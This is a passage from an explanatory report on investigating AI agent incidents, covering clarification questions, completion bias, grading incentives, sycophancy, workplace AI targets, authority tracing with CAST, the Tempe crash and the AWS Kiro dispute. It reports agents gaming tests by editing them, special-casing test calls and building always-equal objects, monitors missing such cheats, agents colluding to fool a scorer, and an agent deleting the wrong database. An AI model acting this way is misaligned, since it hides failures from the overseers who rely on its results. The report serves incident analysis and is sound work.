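| Prompt that left the choice to the model | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Training on examples | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk, trained with rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

CIGAsk, the researchers' own method, rewards a model for asking when a request is ambiguous and penalises it for not asking. It also penalises questions about clear requests. A second reward depends on how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer, so a vague question earns little of this reward even when a question was needed.

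Li and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough, because their prompted models either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. The constant asking is unsurprising, since that prompt required a question each time. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, which is more telling. But this is weak evidence about the agents firms use now, because the model is small and dates from 2024.

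Larger models respond better to prompts. Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked important details. His prompt makes the agent rate its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. When its uncertainty about the request passes a threshold, the harness sends the user a clarifying question instead of carrying out the action. A shopping agent may have trouble choosing a shirt because many are similar or because the customer never mentioned a size, and it needs to ask only in the second case.

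On the household tasks, this prompt improved a measure that combines the share of vague tasks the agent asked about with the share of its questions that concerned vague tasks. The measure was 73% higher than with a prompt that asked for a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with one that also kept earlier scores in the agent's history. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often the agents still guessed. Still, given these gains, a vendor can't cite CIGAsk to argue that no prompt would have made its agent ask.

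A channel that allows only one message may also be too restrictive. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) built 2,250 vague programming tasks and tested eleven coding agents with scripted users. The best agent identified 66% of the missing technical details in its first message and recovered 95% over a longer conversation. The agents took an average of 1.5 to 2.4 turns to recover a detail, but this excludes details they never recovered, so an agent that gives up early can look efficient.

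### The burden of questions

Operators who switch questions off often argue that the questions waste people's time, and the experiments partly support this. In the CLARITI study, nearly two thirds of the best models' questions either had no answer in the full description or asked for something the user had already written. As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

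Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent's work by filling its input with useless text. When they removed the reward for answerable questions from CLARITI's training, the agent solved 24.4% of the tasks, barely more than with no questions. But GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as rarely, and they raised success to 29.6%, so unanswerable questions can't fully explain the lower result.

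A question is easier to answer when it concerns something the user can see or look up. Users could usually supply an error message or a version number, but not the order in which hidden parts of a program run. "Do you mean `customers_2023` or `customers_archive`?" is therefore a good question for the employee, but she would have to investigate before answering "Does any process depend on this database?", and the agent could probably check the access log itself.

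The rule can also account for useless answers. If only a share *a* of questions get a useful answer and the agent otherwise guesses as before, asking is worthwhile when *a* × *p* × *L* > *C*. If 37% of questions get a useful answer, the $20 question about the database still avoids an expected loss of $740. A real employee may know more or less than the experiment's standard, a written description, contained, so the firm should use its own figures if it has them.

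Unnecessary questions add up when most requests are clear. In the data that Li, Wu and Meng used for training, 16% of the requests were ambiguous. At CIGAsk's rates, a system handling 100 such requests would ask about roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be unnecessary even though the method distinguishes the two fairly well. At $20 each, the 36 questions would cost $720.

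Whether that is too much depends on the work. If each ambiguous request carried an expected loss of $2,000, the 14 useful questions could avoid up to $28,000 in losses. If a wrong guess meant only redoing a $50 report, with the same 20% chance of error, those questions could avoid at most $140. The objection therefore justifies switching off questions about reports but not about deletions. An operator who uses one setting to switch off both saves a little time but risks large losses from wrong deletions.

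### Missing channel or unused channel

If the record shows no question from the agent, the agent may have had no way to ask, or it might not have asked even with one. To find out which, the investigator can restore a copy of the server, add a working channel for questions and run the job again many times. The new tool needs a neutral description, such as "sends a question to the person who gave the task". If the description also urges the model to ask when in doubt, the test changes the instructions as well as the channel. The choice of harness also matters, because the same model in UnderSpecBench asked three times as often in one harness as in another.

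Someone has to play the employee in the investigation. Deng, Li and colleagues found that a simulated user that is too helpful spoils the training, because it reveals the whole goal even in reply to a generic question. They used one that revealed a detail only when asked a specific, relevant question. The same rule suits the person playing the employee. If the agent asks "Shall I proceed?", that person should reply "Yes, remove the old database" and not volunteer the database's name.

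For each run, the investigator records whether the agent asked, whether it asked the right thing, and whether it followed the answer. The invented results below are for 100 runs of each version. The original prompt told the agent to finish without consulting anyone.

| Version | Asked | Asked which database | Followed the answer | Deleted the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
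| Channel added, prompt unchanged | 10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Channel added, prompt permits questions | 80 | 72 | 70 | 9 |

Adding the channel alone hardly helps, because the prompt still discourages questions. When the prompt is changed too, the agent deletes the archive far less often. The model can evidently use a channel, so the process contributed to the loss. Testing the new prompt without the channel would show whether the agent stops when it can't ask.

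Other results would point to the model. If the agent asked in only 10 of the last 100 runs, it had a working channel and permission but rarely used them, and the next thing to check is its training. If it asked 80 times but mostly for permission to proceed, it was in the habit of asking but had not recognised the ambiguity. If it asked which database to delete, the answer was `customers_2023`, and it deleted the archive anyway, the model made the error, unless the harness failed to deliver the answer.

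The investigator should also run a version whose instruction names `customers_2023`. If the agent asks just as often in that version, it isn't responding to ambiguity. Such an agent might still save the archive, but it would ask a question about every job, and the firm would probably switch the channel off within a week.

Such a test shows what the model does when it gets a quick reply, but real people may take hours to answer. If the employee was on holiday when the agent deleted the archive, a channel for asking her would have made no difference that day. The firm would then have to compare the failure with an alternative it could have provided, such as a second person who knew the databases or a rule requiring the agent to take a database offline and wait for her return.

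## Checking what was rewarded

An agent that can ask for clarification, and is allowed to, may still delete a database on a guess. One possible reason is *completion bias*, a tendency to finish or answer when it would be better to stop, ask or report failure. Completion bias is easy to allege after a failure, because nearly every damaging action also finishes something. To test the allegation, an investigator has to find out where the system was rewarded more for finishing than for being right, and whether that changed what it did.

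Finishing can pay in three places, and different people control each of them.

| Where finishing can pay | Who decides | How it affects the decision | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | The developer | They shape the network before anyone uses it | The developer's training records, and whether the habit persists under neutral prompts and in other harnesses |
| Instructions and scores of the task | Whoever wrote the prompt, harness or grader | The model reads them, or the harness keeps returning work that fails the check | The input at each step and the grader's rules |
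| Targets for people | Managers | They change what people delegate, how carefully they read and what they approve | Policies, dashboards, messages and workloads |

All three could have played a part in the loss of the customer archive. The developer had trained the agent on tasks where asking a question earned no reward, and the prompt included an instruction to finish without consulting anyone. Suppose the firm also counts how many jobs each employee closes per week. The count was never in the model's input, so it can't explain why the agent chose the archive, though it might explain why a colleague approved the command during a meeting. Nobody could tell from a finding that "the incentives were wrong" which of the three to change.

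### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because most tests give no credit for admitting doubt. A *binary* grader gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is the better choice even when *p* is 1%.

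A binary grader gives no credit for asking for clarification, just as it gives none for "I don't know". If a request could refer to either of two equally plausible databases, guessing earns half a point on average, while asking which one the user means earns nothing. A developer who trains an agent on such tasks rewards it for guessing, intentionally or not.

A penalty for wrong answers can remove this advantage. Let *t* be the confidence below which the model should abstain, and let the grader deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

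*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model's confidence is 0.6, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. With no penalty, the expected score is +0.6 points.

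| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The threshold can also reflect what a mistake costs at work. If asking a question costs $20 and deleting the wrong database costs $10,000, guessing is worthwhile only above 99.8% confidence. A grader with that threshold would deduct 499 points for a wrong deletion. A binary grader deducts nothing, so it treats a wrong deletion as no worse than asking a question.

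Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found binary grading in nine, including SWE-bench, where a code change either passes the tests or doesn't. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in their instructions. They think adding hallucination tests would not be enough, because a model that admitted its doubts would still lose points on all the existing benchmarks.

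The derivation describes the best strategy for a test-taker who cares only about the score. It doesn't measure how far training pushed any particular model towards that strategy. A benchmark score also isn't necessarily a training reward, although developers do try to raise their models' scores.

Kalai and colleagues show that a confident false answer can also originate in *pretraining*, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, before anyone grades its answers. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the resulting model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An investigator therefore can't conclude from a wrong answer alone that the reward was bad.

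Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and they assign much of the responsibility to benchmarks that the whole field uses. They may be right about the benchmarks, but a developer also chooses its own training rewards and can give credit for abstaining without waiting for anyone else.

### What an honest exit changes

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what coding agents do when they can't pass the tests honestly. The researchers altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. In one task, the description implied that a function should return 2, but the altered test required 3. In other versions, they added a second test that contradicted the first. The prompt told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. An agent could pass only by violating the description or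 changing the tests, so the researchers called the pass rate the "cheating rate".

On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected the wrong result, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned whatever it required. Some code counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created an object that was treated as equal to any text, so it would match two different expected values.

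The prompt included an instruction to stop, but the harness made stopping difficult. When a submission failed, the harness reported the failed tests and waited for another attempt, up to ten in total. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a phrase that flagged it for a human.

| Condition, with contradictory tests | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
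|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, no exit | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser prompt, no exit | 66% | not reported | 55% |
| Strict prompt, with exit | 9% | 12% | a much smaller fall |

For GPT-5, the exit prevented about five in six of the cheats, so its absence contributed to the cheating. The remaining 9% are harder to blame on the process, because the agent had a clear description, an instruction to stop and a way to do so. The same exit helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. To find out whether a missing exit contributed to a failure, an investigator therefore has to test the model that failed.

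The experiment changed more than one thing, because the exit came with an instruction to use it. The exit also reduced performance on ordinary tasks by a relatively small amount, because an agent that can stop will sometimes stop when it could have finished.

On a second set of 103 shorter programming problems, switching to the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, with no significant loss of performance on the unaltered problems. It reduced o3's cheating only to 33%. The strict prompt told the agent to stop, explain the conflict and not shape its code to fit the tests. Just removing the phrase "pass all tests" from the loosest prompt still left both models cheating more than 85% of the time. An operator who only deletes "finish the job" from a prompt may therefore change very little.

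Repeated attempts also created some pressure. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. An investigator should check whether the harness sent the agent back after each failure, even if the written instructions never mention a score.

These models date from 2025, so a firm should not apply their cheating rates to the agents it uses now. The tasks were also designed to be impossible, whereas the firm's job was possible once somebody identified the database. The firm can still use the same method. It can rerun its job with an option to end the run that counts as an acceptable result, and compare how often the agent deletes the wrong database with and without that option.

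Signs of completion bias can be easy to miss in a log. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to find the cheating in transcripts. The two monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, an agent had to stop a program from using outdated settings. The agent instead gave those settings priority because the altered test required it, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

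An agent can also focus on the scorer and neglect the task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on the Hugging Face security incident of July 2026. They found that OpenAI's agents had worked together for several days to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. The scorer is therefore part of the explanation, but the finding doesn't identify the training that made the agents focus on it so much.

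### When the reward was in the training

In one well-documented case, a training reward for approval went wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

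OpenAI had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may like a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next week, but the rating records only the first reaction. Sycophancy is different from completion bias, but a developer can produce either by rewarding something that is easy to measure and only partly matches what people need.

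Someone who received bad advice that week might have written a good prompt and had no target to meet. The problem came from a change to the model. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. An investigator who recorded only "GPT-4o" would therefore not know which version gave the advice.

A user could have compared answers from before and after the update and shown that the behaviour had changed. Only OpenAI could trace the change to the ratings, because only it had the training data and could see what else had changed. Its explanation is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own mistake.

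Outsiders would need extensive access to check such an explanation. According to The Decoder, METR said after the Hugging Face incident that independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For more thorough investigations, METR recommends removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

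A firm with an ordinary subscription can do almost none of this. It can show, across many runs with a neutral prompt, that the agent finishes the task when it should ask, but not that a particular reward taught it to do so. If the firm writes "the vendor trained it to finish at any cost" in its report, it should have the vendor's records or an admission from the vendor to support the claim.

### Targets for the people who use AI

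Managers may also put pressure on employees by setting targets for AI use. Amazon's target is a well-known example, though accounts of it differ. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that employees told the Financial Times the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding tasks at least once a week. The target measured how many developers used AI, not how much of their work they did with it. A developer could meet it by using AI once a week, and it gave nobody an obvious reason to approve a bad change.

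Amazon created a stronger incentive with a leaderboard that ranked employees by how many *tokens* (the small units of text that a model processes) they used. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, describes reports that employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon told staff that usage would not affect performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon has since closed the leaderboard, saying it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI.

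The same worry seems to exist elsewhere. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software engineer at "the Windows maker" admits inflating their token use so that they don't appear to use too little AI. These accounts come from anonymous employees, so they show that some people changed their behaviour but not how many. Companies do have a legitimate reason for such incentives. Gil Luria, the analyst who told Roytburg that Amazon's practice didn't sound healthy, also thinks most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive.

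A usage target can contribute to a failure even if the agent and the reviewer are as careful as before. Tom's Hardware reports that some employees used MeshClaw, an internal platform whose agents can start code deployments and sort email, to increase their token counts. If one job in 1,000 goes badly wrong, doubling the number of jobs will double the number of failures on average. An investigator can check for this by finding out who requested the failed job and whether anyone needed the result. If an employee ran the job only to raise a token count, the failure would not have happened if usage had not been counted.

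No such evidence links Amazon's target to the AWS outage, which the company blames on access controls. The target also applied to developers whose tools caused no outage, so it alone can't explain why one tool deleted one environment.

Output targets work differently, because people have to deliver something. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

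| Measure | Before or early in the period | April 2026 or late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in the review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share of pull requests that undo an earlier one | flat, with a slight decline | |

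The last row counts against blaming the target for bad code. If less human review had let many more serious defects through, developers should have had to undo a larger share of the changes. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

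Somebody has to notice a defect before undoing a change, and He and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure captures incidents, undetected defects or code that is hard to maintain. The number of failures can also grow while their share stays flat or falls. By their estimate, adopting and using AI multiplied the pull requests per developer by 1.8 and those that undid earlier work by 1.4, so the share fell even though developers had more failed changes to undo.

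The target itself may have had less effect than its timing suggests. Output rose by only about 10% when it was announced, rose further when individual developers began using AI, and kept growing as they used it more. Every developer faced the same target from the same day, so He and colleagues could not separate its direct effect from other company-wide changes at that time. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting work to raise the count.

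### From a target to a single failure

Even a clear effect on the failure rate would not establish what caused a particular failure. Suppose wrong deletions at the firm rose from 6 to 8 per 1,000 jobs after it began counting closed jobs, and nothing else changed. Counting closed jobs then caused two of the eight failures, and the other six would have happened anyway. We can't tell from these figures whether the lost archive was one of the two or one of the six.

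The firm needs evidence from that afternoon. This could include an approval that took two seconds when the approver used to spend twenty, or a message telling a colleague he was three jobs short for the week. If he had no target, or had already met it, pressure to meet one becomes a much weaker explanation. The investigator should also look at approvals from before the count began, because the target can't have made him stop reading database names if he never read them.

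The same caution applies to the vendor and the operator. The vendor can point to the phrase "finish without consulting anyone" in the operator's prompt, and the operator can point to a benchmark that gives no credit for asking questions. Both are incentives, but identifying them doesn't show that either one changed this decision.

### Whether a learned habit is a model error

Suppose the firm reruns the job with a neutral prompt and a working way to stop, and the agent still deletes a database based on a guess in most runs. The vendor then confirms that its training tasks gave no credit for asking questions. The firm could call this a model error, and the vendor could say its training process was at fault.

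Both are right, because a training reward is part of the process only for those who can change it. The firm gave the agent adequate information, a way to ask questions and no reason to rush, so for the firm this is a model error. The vendor chose the reward, so it should treat the habit as a result of its own process when it investigates.

In the definition of a model error, an "incentive given to the system" has to mean an incentive present in the run, such as the prompt, the score or the response to a failed attempt. If the term included training rewards, almost nothing would count as a model error, because developers could attribute almost any bad behavior to training. A vendor therefore can't defend its model by admitting that it trained the model badly.

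In the firm's actual reruns, however, a channel and permission to use it prevented most of the deletions. Those two changes largely overcame any habit the agent had learned in training. The 9 remaining deletions may be due to model error, so the firm should read those runs individually.

The correction depends on who makes the finding:

| Who acts | Possible correction | What remains afterwards |
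|---|---|---|
| The firm, when the model keeps guessing | Block deletions until the requester has named the database, or use another model. Send the vendor the reruns | The vendor's other customers still have the same model |
| The firm, when its prompt caused the guessing | Permit questions and accept a justified stop as a good result | The agent may still guess where the prompt is silent |
| The firm's managers, when a target affected approvals | Stop counting closed jobs, or also measure how many approvals somebody properly checked | Approvers may be careless for other reasons |
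| The vendor | Reward necessary questions, penalise harmful guesses, retrain and test again | Customers keep the habit until they receive the new model |

A workaround may suit one model better than another. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, giving Claude Opus 4.1 an exit helped little, but making the test files read-only was particularly effective because the model cheated mainly by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more varied ways, so protecting the files still left them several ways to cheat.

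The vendor's correction reaches every customer, so a mistake in it would affect them all. If the new reward gives credit for any question, the agent can earn that credit by asking about instructions that are already clear. The vendor should test the retrained model on clear instructions as well as ambiguous ones.

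## Tracing permissions and authority

A habit of finishing jobs does limited damage if the agent can't delete anything. The investigator therefore also has to establish what authority the agent had, and who gave it that authority. Five questions cover most of this. The firm that lost its customer archive might answer them as follows:

| Question | Where to look | Answer in the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
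| Who set the goal? | Messages and tickets | The employee who asked for the old database to go |
| Who granted access? | Account settings and the history of each credential | An administrator, who gave the agent's account rights over the whole server |
| What could the agent do without approval? | The harness's permission rules | Read everything. A deletion needed one click |
| Who could stop it? | The approval log, and the list of people able to end a run | The colleague in the meeting, until he clicked yes |
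| What did each person believe? | Messages from before the failure, then interviews | The administrator thought approvers checked every deletion. The colleague thought the employee had named the database |

The answers about what each party believed often explain the most. Here the administrator relied on the approver to check the name, and the approver relied on the employee, so nobody checked it.

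### Authority intended, granted and used

*Intended authority* is what the person who set the goal wanted the agent to do. *Granted authority* is everything the agent's accounts, credentials and settings allowed, whether or not anyone meant them to. *Used authority* is what the agent did.

To compare them, an investigator needs the same details for each. Ji and colleagues based their benchmark's design on an access-control model from NIST, the US standards agency. In that model, authorisation depends on the subject (who is acting), the action, the object and the environment.

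| Authority | Subject | Action | Object | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | The agent, for this job | Delete | `customers_2023` | Old server |
| Granted | Anything using the agent's account | Read, change or delete | Every database | Old server |
| Used | The agent, for this job | Delete | `customers_archive` | Old server |

The administrator granted more access than the job needed, which is a fault in the process. The agent also used that access on the wrong object, and the investigator can't tell from the access settings whether the instruction or the model caused this. If the agent had done something its permissions prohibited, the investigator would have to find out whether it got around a control or the control was broken.

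Huang adds that people authorise tasks, permission systems check single operations, and harm depends on the outcome. A log can list 47 approved commands without showing their combined effect, which is a serious problem when damage builds up over many commands. In the firm's case, a single command did the damage, so properly checking that command would have been enough to prevent it.

### How CAST works

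The five questions are a short version of CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a more thorough method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. A *controller* is any person, organisation or program that directs something and receives feedback about it.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* demonstrate the method on Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after its crew tried to take off from a runway that was too short. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, did the analysis.

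1. **Name the hazard and the safety constraint.** The hazard was aircraft using the wrong runway. The constraint was that the people and organisations in control had to prevent this.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Nelson began with the aircraft, then added the crew, then the organisations that directed or informed the crew: the airline, air traffic control, the airport, the chart publisher and the federal regulator. Arrows show instructions and feedback.
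3. **Examine each controller.** The investigator records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs and the context. The crew taxied to runway 26 believing it was runway 22. It was dark, the two runways looked similar from where they stood, and their chart did not show a recent change to the taxi route.
4. **Look for missing feedback and poor coordination.** The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but Comair did not include it in the crew's flight papers. The airport also expected confused pilots to report problems but had set up no way for them to do so.
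5. **Recommend changes to the controls.** An obvious one here is a required comparison of the compass heading with the runway, since Comair had no specified procedure for this.

The aircraft itself had no fault, so an investigator who looked only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong with it.

To apply CAST to an AI agent, the investigator can treat the model as one of the controllers and record what was in its input instead of what a person believed. But some of the method's assumptions don't carry over. The lecture notes advise investigators to assume that people were acting reasonably in their circumstances. That is a good starting point for pilots, but with a model, the investigator has to find out whether it acted reasonably.

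The notes also call human error "a symptom, not a cause" and list flawed management and design among the things that are almost always present. Like Reason's latent conditions, such flaws exist in every organisation, so each flaw found using CAST still needs the counterfactual test.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Few accidents involving an automated system are as fully documented. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's sensor data, video of its operator, phone records and simulations by the manufacturer. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, contains most of what a CAST analysis needs, though it does not follow the CAST format.

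The hazard was a test car hitting somebody on a public road. The constraint was that the driving system or the human operator had to brake or steer in time. Neither did:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
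| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second pause before any braking, with no alert | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never built up a record of her moving across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after consistently classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

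Uber had designed the one-second pause, called *action suppression*, to prevent violent braking after false alarms. During the pause the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not use it to make the collision less severe.

A rough calculation shows how much each of these decisions mattered. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 20 m/s and was 74 metres from the point where it hit her. Within those limits, it would have needed this distance to stop:

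- while braking built up: 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 26 metres
- at full braking, from 15.1 m/s: 15.1²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

The total is 42 metres. The same arithmetic gives estimates for braking at 1.2 seconds, when about 22 metres remained. The last two rows come from the NTSB.

| Single change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The software predicts her path at 3.9 seconds and brakes within its limits | The car stops with about 32 metres to spare |
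| No pause at 1.2 seconds, same braking limits | The car hits her at about 35 mph instead of 39 |
| No pause at 1.2 seconds, the car's full braking power | The car needs about 21 of the 22 metres, ignoring the time brakes take to respond |
| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| The operator watches the road | She probably avoids the crash or reduces its severity |

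The pause made little difference as long as the braking limits applied. The failure to predict her path and the decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking mattered much more. The simulations were Volvo's and assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate somewhat how well its system would have worked. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. That gave Uber a reason to switch off Volvo's system, but Uber did not replace all of its functions.

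CAST then asks what lay behind each controller's actions:

| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Information or assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Detect people and avoid them | Did not brake in time | Wrong classifications and no history of her movement |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Looked away for long periods | She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode |
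| Uber's test group | Manage the risks of an unfinished system | Switched off Volvo's braking, removed a second operator from the car and rarely reviewed the videos | It expected the remaining operator to recognise a hazard in time |
| Arizona | Protect the public during tests | Required no safety review before testing | Federal guidance gave it no means of evaluating a driving system |
| Federal road safety regulator | Oversee vehicle safety nationally | Left developers' safety self-assessments voluntary | Its guidance was only a summary |

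The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job. The tablet's records show no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a system that usually works.

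Uber could have noticed this from its videos. Instead, it gave the operator an award for her professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017, so its feedback gave her no reason to change how she worked.

Coordination also failed seriously. The design relied on the operator to take over during the pause in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. The driving system lacked the authority to brake hard, and the operator, who had that authority, got the warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Tracing authority can therefore reveal permissions that were too narrow as well as too broad.

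The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's oversight. CAST does not rank causes this way, and the estimates above give little support for doing so, because any of several changes would probably have prevented the death.

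To correct these flaws, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's system available during tests, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to explain, before it allows a test, how they will deal with inattentive operators.

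### What five whys and HFACS tend to miss

Most firms will not draw a control structure for every failure. Many use *five whys*, a technique associated with Toyota, in which the investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why again of each answer. For Tempe, one investigator might trace the missed takeover to the phone, and then to the videos that nobody reviewed. Another might start with the missing braking and end at the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Both chains are accurate, but each omits the causes found in the other. The method is quick and works well when a failure has one main chain of causes. For an AI incident, the investigator should use it at least twice, starting once from the model's action and once from the access that made the action possible.

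*HFACS*, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, is more systematic. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US military aviation from James Reason's work on active and latent failures. It sorts causes into unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. These categories would cover both the operator's distraction and Uber's failure to review the videos. But none naturally fits software that misclassifies a person, and the original four levels end at the organisation, which leaves out Arizona and the federal regulator.

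Sorting causes into categories also hides the relations between them. "Operator distracted" and "no alert" would be separate entries, although the danger came from a design that depended on the operator and did not warn her. However, an organisation can count HFACS categories across hundreds of accidents, which is hard to do with CAST diagrams.

### The AWS interruption: was it "not AI"?

In the dispute over Amazon's coding tool Kiro, nobody outside the company has the kind of records the NTSB had. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* and PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* set out both sides. The Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon responded through spokespeople and a public statement.

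| Question | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 | A brief interruption to a cost-tracking service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Who granted access? | Engineers let Kiro make changes | An engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Who chose to delete? | Kiro | No public answer |
| Could anyone stop it? | Engineers let it work "without intervention" | Kiro asks for authorisation before any action |
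| Did AI matter? | AI tools had caused the outages, which were foreseeable | The involvement of AI was a coincidence |

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources do not deny that the permissions were too broad, and Amazon has not publicly denied that Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the company had the problem.

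The conflict over approval is more important. If Kiro asked before acting, somebody may have approved the deletion, and the investigator needs to know what that person saw. If engineers had let it act without asking, Amazon's description of Kiro's usual behaviour doesn't apply to this run. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, reports that Kiro normally needed two people to sign off its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. If that is right, the misconfigured role may have both allowed the deletion and removed the need for sign-off.

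Even then, the role leaves the first of the three conditions for such an outage unexplained:

P(outage) = P(chooses deletion) × P(access allows it) × P(nobody stops it)

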